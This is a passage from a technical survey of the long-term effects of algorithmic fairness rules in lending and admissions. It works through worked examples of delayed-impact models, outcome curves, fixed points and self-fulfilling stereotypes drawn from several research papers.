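| Refused | Lower twin only | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Refused | Neither | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

If both are approved and repay, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.24, because 20% of a high tier is more than 20% of a low one. If both are refused and would have defaulted, the gap shrinks to 0.16, so a lender that looked only at the gap would prefer this result, even though both have lost a fifth of their tier.

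The multiplicative form is a modelling choice. Tang and colleagues took it from evolutionary theory, where it is common, rather than estimating it from lending data. If approval and repayment added 0.1 to each tier instead, the twins would end at 0.5 and 0.7 and the gap would stay at 0.20.

Each tier is also a probability of repaying, so we can compare decision rules by the average tier that results. For example, if the lender approves both twins, the lower twin has a 40% chance of reaching 0.48 and a 60% chance of staying at 0.40, so their average tier is 0.432.

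| Rule | Lower twin's average | Higher twin's average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Approve both | 0.432 | 0.672 | 0.240 |
| Refuse both | 0.352 | 0.552 | 0.200 |
| Approve only those who would repay | 0.384 | 0.624 | 0.240 |
| Approve only the lower twin | 0.432 | 0.552 | 0.120 |

Approving both twins produces the same average gap as predicting repayment perfectly, but leaves both twins better off. Refusing both leaves the average gap unchanged and makes both worse off. Of these rules, only approving the lower twin and refusing the higher one narrows the gap on average, but it violates counterfactual fairness and lowers the higher twin's average.

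### What one round can achieve

Tang and colleagues' impossibility theorem for a single round applies when tiers, decisions and repayment all depend on group membership. Balance is still possible in the special circumstances it lists, such as when the twins' tiers have exactly the right ratio. Suppose the lender approves the lower twin, who starts at 0.4 and repays, and refuses the higher twin, who starts at 0.6 and would have defaulted. Their tiers become 0.4 × 1.2 and 0.6 × 0.8, both 0.48. If the higher twin had started at 0.61, that twin's tier would have ended at 0.488. When tiers can take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of an exact match is zero.

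The remaining circumstances depend on the ceiling at 1. Either the lender approves everyone and only one group would repay, or everyone would repay and the lender approves only one group. In both cases, the twins must each start close enough to the ceiling to reach it. In the first case, for example, if α_D = 0.3 and α_Y = 0.1, approval raises a defaulter's tier by 20% and a repayer's by 40%. The twin who defaults would need to start at 0.84 or above, and the twin who repays at 0.72 or above.

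These conditions come from requiring that group membership have no effect on anyone's new tier, a stricter requirement than tier balancing. The proof therefore shows that one round cannot, in general, close every counterfactual gap.

The same distinction affects Tang and colleagues' argument that if groups are already balanced, decisions satisfying demographic parity will keep them balanced. Suppose half of each group has a tier of 0.4 and the other half has 0.6, with α_D = 0.1 and α_Y = 0. The lender approves the higher half of group 0 and the lower half of group 1, which satisfies demographic parity. Group 0 ends with tiers of 0.36 and 0.66, and group 1 with 0.44 and 0.54. The groups are no longer balanced, and even their averages differ, at 0.51 and 0.49. To preserve balance, the lender also needs to approve people at each tier at the same rate in both groups.

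### Perfect and counterfactually fair predictions

Tang and colleagues then ask whether a round can at least bring twins closer on average. They conclude that the average gap always grows under a perfect predictor, which approves exactly those who would repay. To prove this, they assume that a twin who would repay is more likely to have the higher tier than a twin who would default, and that all pairs of tiers with the same twin ahead are equally likely.

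The proof sums the changes in the gap only for twins where one would repay and the other would default. It leaves out twins who would both repay, whose gap usually grows, and twins who would both default, whose gap shrinks. This omission matters if many people have low tiers. For example, if twins have tiers of 0.1 and 0.2 and both parameters are 0.1, a perfect predictor gives them average new tiers of 0.084 and 0.176. The gap shrinks from 0.100 to 0.092, but both twins are worse off on average. If twins stay below the ceiling and keep their order, perfect prediction widens their average gap when their tiers add up to more than 0.5 and narrows it when they add up to less.

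For CF predictors, Tang and colleagues prove that narrowing is possible but not guaranteed. They set α_Y to zero, so only decisions affect tiers. With α_D = 0.1, approval takes twins at 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.66, a gap of 0.22. Refusal takes them to 0.36 and 0.54, a gap of 0.18. Whether the average gap narrows depends on how many pairs the lender approves and refuses. The theorem gives the condition

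approved pairs / refused pairs < (1 + α_D)³

which allows up to 1.331 approved pairs for each refused pair when α_D = 0.1. Because α_D is below 0.5, the ratio must always be below 27/8, or about 3.4. The theorem counts only twins who differ in whether they would repay, but with α_Y at zero repayment has no effect on anyone's tier, so the other pairs should count too.

The ratio can exceed 1 only because the ceiling limits how far apart an approved pair near the top can move. If nobody is near the ceiling and approved and refused pairs start with similar gaps, the counterfactual gap narrows only if the lender refuses more pairs than it approves. The narrowing then comes from refusals, each of which lowers both twins' tiers.

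### Simulations over 20 rounds

Tang and colleagues also ran their model for 20 rounds. In simulated populations with perfect predictions, the gap between the two groups' tiers grew, whether the initial tiers followed a truncated normal or a uniform distribution.

The CF predictor was tested with initial tiers taken from the same 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues used, and was retrained after every round. The gap narrowed until about round 12, then widened again. The gap did not clearly narrow with a predictor trained only for accuracy on the same scores.

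These runs show what the model can produce, but they are weak evidence about real borrowers, because the credit scores supplied only the starting point and the assumed equation generated every later change. The runs also don't test the theorems directly, since they tracked gaps between groups and the theorems are about gaps between twins. Still, the reversal shows why a result for one round is not enough to predict the long run. A lender that stopped checking after ten rounds would have seen the gap narrowing and missed the later increase.

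## Testing equal approval and equal opportunity rules on future scores

A lender that knows how a loan changes a borrower's score on average can forecast the gap between groups without modelling how each borrower would have fared under a different decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* to test whether demographic parity and equal opportunity raise the disadvantaged group's later scores.

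### What a loan does to a borrower and to the lender

In Liu and colleagues' credit experiments, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. The expected change for a borrower who repays with probability p is therefore 225p − 150, which is zero when p is two thirds. On average, borrowers above that probability gain points and those below it lose them.

The lender has its own break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit, counting a repaid loan as 1, is

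p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is zero when p is 80%. A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying helps the borrower on average but costs the lender money.

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender is always stricter than it would need to be to keep borrowers' scores from falling on average, because it loses the amount lent when a borrower defaults and earns only the interest when one repays. Under this assumption, they prove that a lender that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score.

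### Approval rates that help and approval rates that harm

To get the average change for a group, Liu and colleagues multiply the share of the group at each score by the approval rate at that score and by the expected change, then add up the results. Refused applicants count as zero. In this invented example, the two groups have the same repayment chances at the same score but different numbers of people at each score:

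| Chance of repaying | Applicants per 100 in group 0 | Applicants per 100 in group 1 | Expected score change per loan | Lender's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 10 | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 10 | 40 | −82.5 | −2.5 |

A profit-maximizing lender approves 70% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Group 1's average score then rises by 10.5 points (20 × 52.5 / 100). If the lender approves more of group 1 in descending order of score, each further loan goes to someone no more likely to repay than the last. The change in the group's average score therefore rises at first, levels off and then falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between approval rate and average score change the outcome curve.

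| Approval rate in group 1 | Average score change in group 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0 to +10.5 | Improvement, but less than under profit maximisation |
| 20% to 44% | +10.5 to +12, with the peak at 40% | Improvement, and more than under profit maximisation |
| 44% to 65% | +10.5 down to about 0 | Improvement, but less than under profit maximisation |
| About 65% | 0 | Stagnation |
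| Above 65% | Below 0, reaching −28.5 at 100% | Decline |

Liu and colleagues call a decline in a group's scores "active harm". They call it "relative harm" when the group does worse than it would under a profit-maximising lender, even if its scores still rise.

### Where demographic parity and equal opportunity can land

A lender that must follow a fairness rule chooses the most profitable approval rates the rule allows. Where those rates fall on the curve depends partly on the groups' relative sizes.

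Suppose a lender subject to demographic parity is deciding whether to raise the shared approval rate from 60% to 70%. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, the lender makes nine extra loans to group 0 for each extra loan to group 1. It earns 4.5 on those nine and loses 2.5 on the one, so it raises the rate. If group 1 makes up 20% of applicants, the lender makes only four extra loans to group 0 for each one to group 1. It would earn 2 on those four, which is less than the 2.5 loss, so it stays at 60%.

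The same calculation for equal opportunity uses the share of good payers whom the lender approves. The results for both rules are:

| Group 1's share of applicants | Rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Score change in group 0 | Score change in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 70% | 20% | +36.8 | +10.5 |
| 40% | Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | +21.0 | +12.0 |
| 40% | Equal opportunity | 51% | 40% | +27.0 | +12.0 |
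| 20% | Demographic parity | 60% | 60% | +31.5 | +4.5 |
| 20% | Equal opportunity | 67% | 60% | +35.4 | +4.5 |
| 10% | Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | +36.8 | −3.8 |
| 10% | Equal opportunity | 67% | 60% | +35.4 | +4.5 |
| 5% | Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | +36.8 | −3.8 |
| 5% | Equal opportunity | 70% | 65% | +36.8 | +0.1 |

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Demographic parity produces the best result for group 1 when the group is large, but a decline when it is small. A small disadvantaged group is most at risk of getting too many loans that its members cannot repay, because the lender can cover its losses with profits from the larger group.

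The group gap widens in every row because group 0 has more people who gain from a loan. It widens least, by 9 points, under demographic parity when group 1 makes up 40% of applicants. The gap widens less than with no rule mostly because the lender refuses people in group 0 who would probably have repaid, so a smaller increase does not show that group 1 gained much.

Equal opportunity is the more cautious rule in this example, but not always. Liu and colleagues found cases in which it causes a decline and demographic parity causes an improvement, as well as the reverse. They prove that equal opportunity is safer when three conditions hold: the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with one shifted below the other; the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score; and approving everyone above the disadvantaged group's average raises that average.

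Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose two groups are equally large. In group 1, the disadvantaged group, 30 of 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. In group 0, half have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. A lender that maximises profit approves 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. It therefore approves 79% of the good payers in group 1 but only 56% of those in group 0. The most profitable way to equalise these shares is to cut approvals in group 1 to 21%, which lowers that group's average gain from 15.8 points to 11.2. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that would otherwise have the lower approval rate.

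Errors in the scores strengthen the case for a fairness rule. Suppose a lender ranks group 1's applicants correctly but underestimates their chances of repaying, so it approves only 10% of them. Their average gain is 5.3 points, and any approval rate between 10% and 58% would give them a larger gain. With accurate scores, that range was only 20% to 44%.

### Aiming at the later score directly

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that does not compare groups. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most within that budget. In the first example, a 40% approval rate would raise the average score most, but the 20 extra loans would cost the lender 10 units of profit, all it earns from group 1. With a budget of 5 units, the lender would approve 30%, for an average gain of 11.3 points.

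This approach is only as good as the lender's predictions of score changes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) addresses part of that uncertainty with a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the user chooses.

### Results on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied their model to the same American credit scores that Milli and colleagues used. They counted a borrower as defaulting if any debt went unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months, and set the black minority at 18% of the population.

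When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a later simulation of repeated lending, likewise found that approving creditworthy people in both groups at similar rates is close to what a profit-maximising lender does.

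When a default cost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, no rule lowered average scores. The lender then breaks even at a 91% chance of repayment, while borrowers' scores rise on average above 67%. The lender therefore refuses many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can increase lending further without lowering average scores.

The scores and repayment rates in these experiments are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the score changes themselves: a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. If default removed only 75 points, borrowers with more than a 50% chance of repaying would gain points on average, and many of the loans added under demographic parity would then help borrowers. The experiments therefore show only that demographic parity could lower black borrowers' scores under plausible assumptions.

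### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this credit model can be restated as performative prediction. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) restate it this way in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* and ask when a fairer policy would benefit the lender as well as applicants.

The test starts with policies that are each the best possible on existing records for some balance between the lender's losses and fairness. It applies each policy once, updates everyone's score, and then applies the same policy to the changed population. One policy dominates another if, on the population it creates, it does at least as well on both losses and fairness and better on one of them.

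Their main theorem uses a standard of fairness named after the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to reduce the losses of the worse-off group. In the simplest version, a group's loss is its refusal rate. Suppose that, on average, a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point becomes less costly to the lender if approved than if refused. Then any policy that gives fairness little or no weight is dominated by a fairer one.

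An applicant with exactly an 80% chance of repaying illustrates the condition. The lender expects to earn nothing from the first loan. Suppose the applicant's chance of repaying rises to 88% if they repay and falls below 80% if they default. After a repayment, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.4. After a default, the lender refuses the next loan and neither earns nor loses money. The expected profit in the second round is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the lender had refused the applicant at first, it would expect to earn nothing in either round.

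For a lender that counts only the profits and losses on its loans, Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general formula:

gain from approval = cost of a default × (chance of repaying after one repayment − break-even chance)

With the numbers above, the gain is 4 × (0.88 − 0.80) = 0.32. It is positive whenever repaying a loan makes someone more likely to repay the next. The lender then also benefits from approving people slightly below the break-even point, because the gain outweighs the small expected loss on their first loans. These approvals help the borrowers too, as long as their chance of repaying stays above two-thirds. Below that, their scores are expected to fall.

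The result is weaker if fairness means equalizing the groups' losses, because the lender can do that by refusing more people in the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested both versions on the same credit data, with black applicants making up 12% of the population. A default cost five times what a repaid loan earned, and a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. Under the Rawlsian standard, lowering the cut-off for black applicants reduced the lender's later losses. Under the equalizing standard, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to as much as 700, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

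The more repayment raised a score, the further the Rawlsian lender should lower its cut-off. The profit-maximising cut-off for black applicants was about 655. Policies with cut-offs above roughly 620 were dominated when repayment added 37.5 points, as were those above 580 when it added 75 points and those above 550 when it added 150.

These comparisons omit some of the lender's losses and some of the harm to applicants. They measure the lender's losses only after scores have changed, which excludes the extra losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are negligible if the cut-off is just below the break-even point but could be substantial if it is 75 or 100 points lower. The comparisons also count only refusals as harm to applicants, so someone who defaults, loses 150 points and still qualifies for another loan is treated as unharmed.

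### When the lender gains because applicants become less qualified

If a lender judges its policy by accuracy, refusing someone who would have repaid also counts as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that such a lender can appear to improve by making people less creditworthy.

Suppose both kinds of error count as 1, so the break-even point is a 50% chance of repayment, and repaying does not raise anyone's score. Refusing an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying has an expected error of 0.5. If the lender approves this applicant and they default, their chance of repaying drops to 10%, and refusing them next time has an expected error of 0.1. If they repay, the expected error stays at 0.5. The average later error is therefore 0.3, which is lower only because a default would hurt the applicant's chance of repaying and make the outcome easier to predict.

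Valdrighi and colleagues found the same effect in the credit data when they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender gave fairness more weight, black applicants became less likely to repay, while both the lender's accuracy and the fairness measure improved. A lender that counted only profits and losses on its loans saw no such improvement. An institution that reports gains in both accuracy and fairness should therefore report whether people became more likely to repay.

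### The price of fairness in the short and long term

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much a lender must give up to control the group gap itself. Their fairness rule sets a limit on the difference between the two groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. The price of fairness is the share of profit lost in the worst case:

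price = 1 − (highest profit within the limit / highest profit without it)

They prove that the share of profit the lender loses approaches 100% in a single round as the permitted gap approaches zero. Suppose a default costs the lender only twice what a repaid loan earns, so that the lender, like the borrowers, breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repayment. The two groups are the same size. Everyone in group 0 scores 700 and is certain to repay, and everyone in group 1 scores 699 and has a two-thirds chance of repaying. The lender profits only from group 0, but lending to everyone in it would raise that group's average score by 75 points, while loans to group 1 would leave its average unchanged. If the permitted gap is 10 points, the lender can approve only 12% of group 0 and loses 88% of its profit. If the permitted gap is 1 point, it can't approve anyone in group 0.

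The example is extreme, since a difference of one point separates certain repayment from a one-third risk of default. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can also be high when the two groups are almost identical, provided the lender never makes loans that are bad for both sides, but only if the permitted gap is also very small. If 1% of group 0 were certain to repay and everyone else except a matching 1% of group 1 were too risky to approve, lending to that 1% of group 0 would raise the group's average by only 0.75 points, so a 10-point limit would cost the lender nothing.

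Over many rounds, the average profit a lender gives up can fall close to zero. Jabbari and Wang study an "investment" policy that approves people whose scores are likely to rise, even if the lender loses money on them at first. In one version, the lender keeps lending only to those who have repaid every time. Most of these people eventually reach the maximum score, where the lender earns the most from each of them. The early losses are finite, so they become negligible when averaged over enough rounds.

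The theorem for this version relies on the strong assumptions that everyone worth investing in is very unlikely to default and that each repayment cuts their risk of default by at least two thirds. If the maximum score is 100 and group 0's advantage among these people is 10 points, their risk of default must be well below 10%. In the credit example, though, someone with a 30% chance of defaulting is still worth investing in. A second version drops these assumptions but requires the lender to observe each person over several loans before updating their score.

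Neither version closes the whole gap, because people whose expected score change is negative never get a loan. Their scores don't change, so the permitted gap has to be large enough to allow for them.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than a short-sighted lender or either of two policies that limited the gap in each round. However, in the settings they list for this simulated population, repayment adds 2 points to a borrower's score and default removes 14, while the lender gains as much from a repayment as it loses from a default. The lender therefore profits on average from anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but scores rise on average only above 87.5%. This violates the assumption that loans profitable to the lender also raise borrowers' scores on average. As a result, the short-sighted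 lender lowers the scores of its own future customers, which would make the investment policy look unusually good.

### If a refusal also lowers scores

Like Jabbari and Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. They acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. In their model, the only effect of wrongly refusing people is a wider gap, because their scores stay the same while others' rise.

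The assumption affects which rule looks harmful. In the first example, with group 1 as 10% of applicants, demographic parity approves 70% of the group and profit maximisation only 20%. The average change in the group's score depends on what each refusal costs:

| Points lost after a refusal | Profit maximisation | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.5 | −3.8 |
| 10 | +2.5 | −6.8 |
| 28.5 | −12.3 | −12.3 |
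| 50 | −29.5 | −18.8 |

If a refusal lowers a person's score by more than 28.5 points, group 1 does better under demographic parity, even though its average score still falls. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a drop of 50 points, which makes a loan better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show how to add the drop from refusals to their model, and their results still hold if a profit-maximising lender does not lower the group's average score. In this example, such a lender does lower the average once a refusal lowers a person's score by about 13 points.

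A lending decision can have a small effect on credit scores but a large effect on other outcomes. Someone who can't borrow to replace a broken van may lose their income, and a lender that tracks only credit scores would miss this.

Harmful refusals can also distort the equal opportunity measure. Valdrighi and colleagues show that if a refusal harms people more than a default would, a lender can improve its measured fairness by refusing more people. Among those refused, the measure counts only people who would have repaid, and some become too poorly qualified to count after being refused.

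The long-term investment policy is also vulnerable because it refuses the same people in every round. If it excludes 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, and each refusal lowers a person's score by 5 points, the refusals alone widen the gap between the groups' average scores by 1.5 points per round until the excluded people reach the lowest possible score.

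## Following group gaps over many rounds

A lender that keeps a predictor in use for years needs to know where the gap between groups will settle, as well as which way it moves first. The usual way to find out is to follow each group's qualification rate, which in lending is the share of its members who would repay, in three steps:

1. Write the group's rate next round as a function of its rate now.
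2. Find the fixed points, the rates that the function leaves unchanged.
3. Test whether each fixed point is stable, meaning that a group that starts nearby moves towards it.

### From one round to the long run

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, split next round's good payers into those who already were good payers and those who have become so. If α is the current rate, the next rate is

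α′ = g1 × α + g0 × (1 − α)

Here g1 is the chance that someone who would repay now would still repay next round, and g0 is the chance that someone who would default now becomes able to repay. Both depend on the lender's decisions. Suppose these are the chances of being a good payer next round in group 0:

| | If refused | If approved |
|---|---|---|
| Would default now | 20% | 40% |
| Would repay now | 70% | 90% |

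The lender in the background section approves 75% of good payers and 25% of people who would default. This gives g1 = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85 and g0 = 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25, so α′ = 0.25 + 0.6α. The fixed point is g0/(1 − g1 + g0), which is 62.5% here.

The fixed point is stable if the slope of the function is between −1 and 1. Here the slope is 0.6, so the distance to the fixed point shrinks by 40% each round. If the slope is between −1 and 0, the group overshoots the fixed point each round and approaches it from alternating sides. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, a group that starts slightly off the fixed point moves further away.

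If group 1 has the same chances, both groups' rates approach 62.5%. Starting rates of 60% and 40% become 61% and 49% after one round, so the gap falls from 20 points to 12. It then falls to 7.2 and continues to shrink toward zero.

Now suppose every chance in the table is ten points lower for group 1. Its function becomes α′ = 0.15 + 0.6α, with a fixed point of 37.5%, and the gap follows

next gap = 10 points + 0.6 × current gap

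which settles at 25 points. A gap of 20 points grows to 22 in the first round, while a gap of 40 points falls to 34. A one-round test would conclude that the predictor harms equality in the first case and helps it in the second, but all it detects is whether the gap starts below or above 25 points. Valdrighi and colleagues list a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues among the works showing that decisions that are fair in every round can still fail to be fair over the whole period.

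### When the starting point decides

These examples kept approval rates constant, but a lender that retrains its predictor changes them as the group changes. Beliefs about a group can then become self-fulfilling. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analysed this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In Coate and Loury's model, as *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) describes it, workers decide whether to become qualified, employers see only a test result, and the groups start out equal except in what employers believe about them.

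An invented lending version shows how this works. Of the people who would repay, 40% have a clearly good record and 60% an unclear one. Of those who would default, 60% have a clearly bad record and 40% an unclear one. A default costs the lender 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment. An applicant with an unclear record repays with probability

0.6α / [0.6α + 0.4(1 − α)]

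which reaches 60% when α is 50%. The lender therefore approves unclear records only in a group where at least half the members would repay.

A loan is worth 1 to each person, and the cost of becoming able to repay varies evenly between 0 and 1. If the lender approves unclear records, becoming a good payer raises a person's chance of approval from 40% to 100%, so 60% of people find it worthwhile. If the lender refuses unclear records, the chance rises only from zero to 40%, so only 40% do. Half of each group reconsiders in each round, which gives

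- α′ = 0.5α + 0.3 if α is at least 50%
- α′ = 0.5α + 0.2 if α is below 50%

Both 60% and 40% are stable fixed points, each with a slope of 0.5. Between them is a tipping point at 50%.

| Start (group 0, group 1) | After one round | After two rounds | Long run | Gap at the start and in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 52% | 65%, 56% | 62.5%, 58% | 60%, 60% | 18, then 0 |
| 52%, 48% | 56%, 44% | 58%, 42% | 60%, 40% | 4, then 20 |
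| 45%, 20% | 42.5%, 30% | 41.3%, 35% | 40%, 40% | 25, then 0 |

Only the smallest initial gap lasts, because it is the only one where the groups start on opposite sides of the tipping point. Once the groups reach 60% and 40%, the lender's data support its policy, because people with unclear records in group 1 repay only half the time. Retraining on accurate data would change nothing. The lender cannot tell from its data that group 1 would have reached 60% under the rule it applies to group 0.

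Suppose the lender then has to judge unclear records without knowing the applicant's group. Its decision depends on the overall repayment rate. If group 0 makes up 60% of applicants, that rate is 52%, so the lender approves all unclear records and the gap closes as group 1's repayment rate rises to 60%. If group 0 makes up only 40%, the overall rate is 48% and the lender refuses all unclear records, which also closes the gap, but by lowering group 0's rate to 40%.

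### Raising one group or lowering the other

Mouzannar and colleagues find a similar split when they study demographic parity. They assume that an institution knows exactly who is qualified, so without a fairness rule it selects every qualified person and nobody else. A lender with the costs above and repayment rates of 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1 can equalise approvals by refusing a third of the good payers in group 0 or by approving a third of the people in group 1 who would default. Mouzannar and colleagues call the first option under-acceptance and the second over-acceptance.

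Over-acceptance is more profitable when

group 0's share of applicants × gain from a repaid loan > group 1's share × loss from a default

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5, the lender chooses it if group 0 makes up more than 60% of applicants.

Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups respond in the same way to the approval rates within their own group. If each round without a fairness rule shrinks any difference between two rates by at least a fixed proportion, the gap closes without intervention. They prove that under-acceptance then closes the gap too, but the lender never makes more profit in any round than it would without the rule. Over-acceptance can prevent the gap from closing.

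Suppose the function is α′ = 0.2 + 0.6α − kb, where b is the share of the whole group that would default but gets a loan, and k measures how much those loans hurt the group's later qualifications. Group 0 is at its fixed point of 50% and group 1 is at 40%. Over-acceptance makes b equal to the gap, so the gap multiplies by 0.6 + k each round:

- With no fairness rule, the gap falls from 10 points to 6 and then 3.6.
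- If the extra loans leave people in debt and k is 0.5, it grows from 10 points to 11 and then 12.1.
- If the loans help people become good payers and k is −0.2, it falls from 10 points to 4 and then 1.6.

The second and third cases match the two sides of a dispute over the "mismatch hypothesis" in university admissions, which holds that admitting underqualified students leaves fewer people qualified later. Mouzannar and colleagues show that either side can be right, depending on how people respond. They also prove that over-acceptance can benefit the institution more in total than having no fairness rule, if the groups become equal slowly without the rule and fast enough with it.

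When there are several stable fixed points, under-acceptance is the more reliable way to reach equality. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that it leads to equality if qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round, and if the disadvantaged group does not start exactly on a tipping point. However, the equalised population can end up less qualified than it would have been without the rule. Over-acceptance is not guaranteed to lead to equality, but when it does, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been otherwise.

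Mouzannar and colleagues offer one historical example of a gap that closed while both groups' rates rose. In 1967, 13% of American men aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015, 32% of men and 33% of women had one. They use this example to argue that populations change gradually, without the jumps that a round-by-round model can produce. The figures don't show which kind of response closed the gap.

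### Approval that helps and approval that discourages

In Mouzannar and colleagues' model, the groups respond identically. Zhang and colleagues allow the groups to differ in how they respond and in which features their qualified members show. They also assume the lender sees only features and recalculates its cut-offs every round to maximise immediate profit.

Their results depend most on how approval affects people. Approval may give people resources and confidence, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also give them less reason to become or stay qualified, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. The earlier table shows a leg-up effect, because approval always raised the chance of being a good payer next round. Swapping the table's two columns would turn it into an example of the lack of motivation effect.

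Suppose again that group 1's chances are ten points lower throughout. With no fairness rule, the lender approves 80% of good payers and 30% of people who would default in group 0, but 70% and 20% in group 1. Equal opportunity requires it to use 75% and 25% for both. Keeping those rates constant for simplicity, the groups settle at:

| Effect of approval | Rule | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
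| Leg-up | None | 65.0% | 35.0% | 30.0 |
| Leg-up | Equal opportunity | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25.0 |
| Lack of motivation | None | 56.7% | 43.3% | 13.3 |
| Lack of motivation | Equal opportunity | 58.3% | 41.7% | 16.7 |

The fairness rule moves approvals from group 0 to group 1 in both cases, which helps group 1 only if being approved helps its members. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally for demographic parity and equal opportunity. When equally qualified people show the same features in both groups but the groups respond differently, both rules narrow the long-run gap under a leg-up and widen it under a lack of motivation (or, at the limit, leave it unchanged). Group 1 stays behind in either case. The proof requires a unique fixed point and doesn't cover mixed cases, in which approval encourages qualified people and discourages unqualified ones, or the reverse.

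A fairness rule can also create a gap. Zhang and colleagues consider groups that would reach equal rates in the long run without a rule, but where equally qualified people show different features in each group. They prove that either rule then makes the long-run rates unequal, because the lender can no longer use the pair of cut-offs that kept them equal.

When the groups differ only in their features, equal opportunity and demographic parity can have different effects. Suppose people who would repay look alike in both groups, people who would default look worse in group 1, approval makes people more likely to repay in the future, and repaid loans are profitable enough compared with defaults. Then equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts group 1 ahead.

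Zhang and colleagues' simulations with American credit scores gave more mixed results. They started from the scores of black and white borrowers and assumed that approval makes people more likely to repay in future. Demographic parity generally brought the groups to equal repayment rates when both responded in the same way. Equal opportunity did so only if people who would repay but were refused a loan were very likely to remain good payers. If that chance was low, equal opportunity widened the gap as loans became more helpful to people who would otherwise default. These results are consistent with the theorem, which requires good payers to look alike in both groups, because good payers differed between groups in the credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied.

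Cut-offs alone cannot close every gap. In the leg-up example, group 0 would settle at 40% if the lender refused everybody and at 80% if it approved everybody, while group 1 would settle at 20% and 60%. The lender could therefore bring both groups to any shared rate between 40% and 60% by giving them different cut-offs. If the ranges did not overlap, equality would require changing the chances themselves, for example by helping refused applicants pay off their debts.

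A fixed point may also exist without the population ever settling there. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one exists whenever the cut-offs change continuously with the qualification rates. But they also used the COMPAS data to simulate decisions about whom to imprison, and the reoffending rate sometimes swung back and forth indefinitely. Whether it appeared to be improving or worsening then depended on which rounds were compared. These swings occurred in 29% of the settings in which prison made reoffending less likely, and in none of those in which it made reoffending more likely.

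### One rule for groups with different features

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to cases where qualified people have different features in different groups. As in Penn and Patty's model, people become qualified if the better chance of acceptance is worth the cost. The institution then picks the one rule for all groups that maximises its profit on the resulting population.

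Suppose a college admits students by test score. Group 0 has better access to coaching, so only its members who score above 70 out of 100 are really qualified, compared with everyone above 50 in group 1. The groups are the same size, a qualified student gains the college as much as an unqualified one costs it, admission is worth 0.5 to each student, and the cost of becoming qualified again varies evenly between 0 and 1. Liu, Wilson and colleagues' formulas give three fixed points:

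| Cut-off | Qualified in group 0 | Qualified in group 1 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.7% | 50.0% | Yes |
| 58.3 | 41.7% | 41.7% | No |
| 70 | 50.0% | 30.0% | Yes |

A cut-off of 70 rejects the 40% of qualified students in group 1 who score between 50 and 70, so fewer people in that group try to qualify. The college then loses fewer qualified students by keeping the cut-off high. At a cut-off of 50, some unqualified students in group 0 get in, which gives that group less reason to study. The balanced outcome would not last, because any small disturbance would make one of the other cut-offs more profitable.

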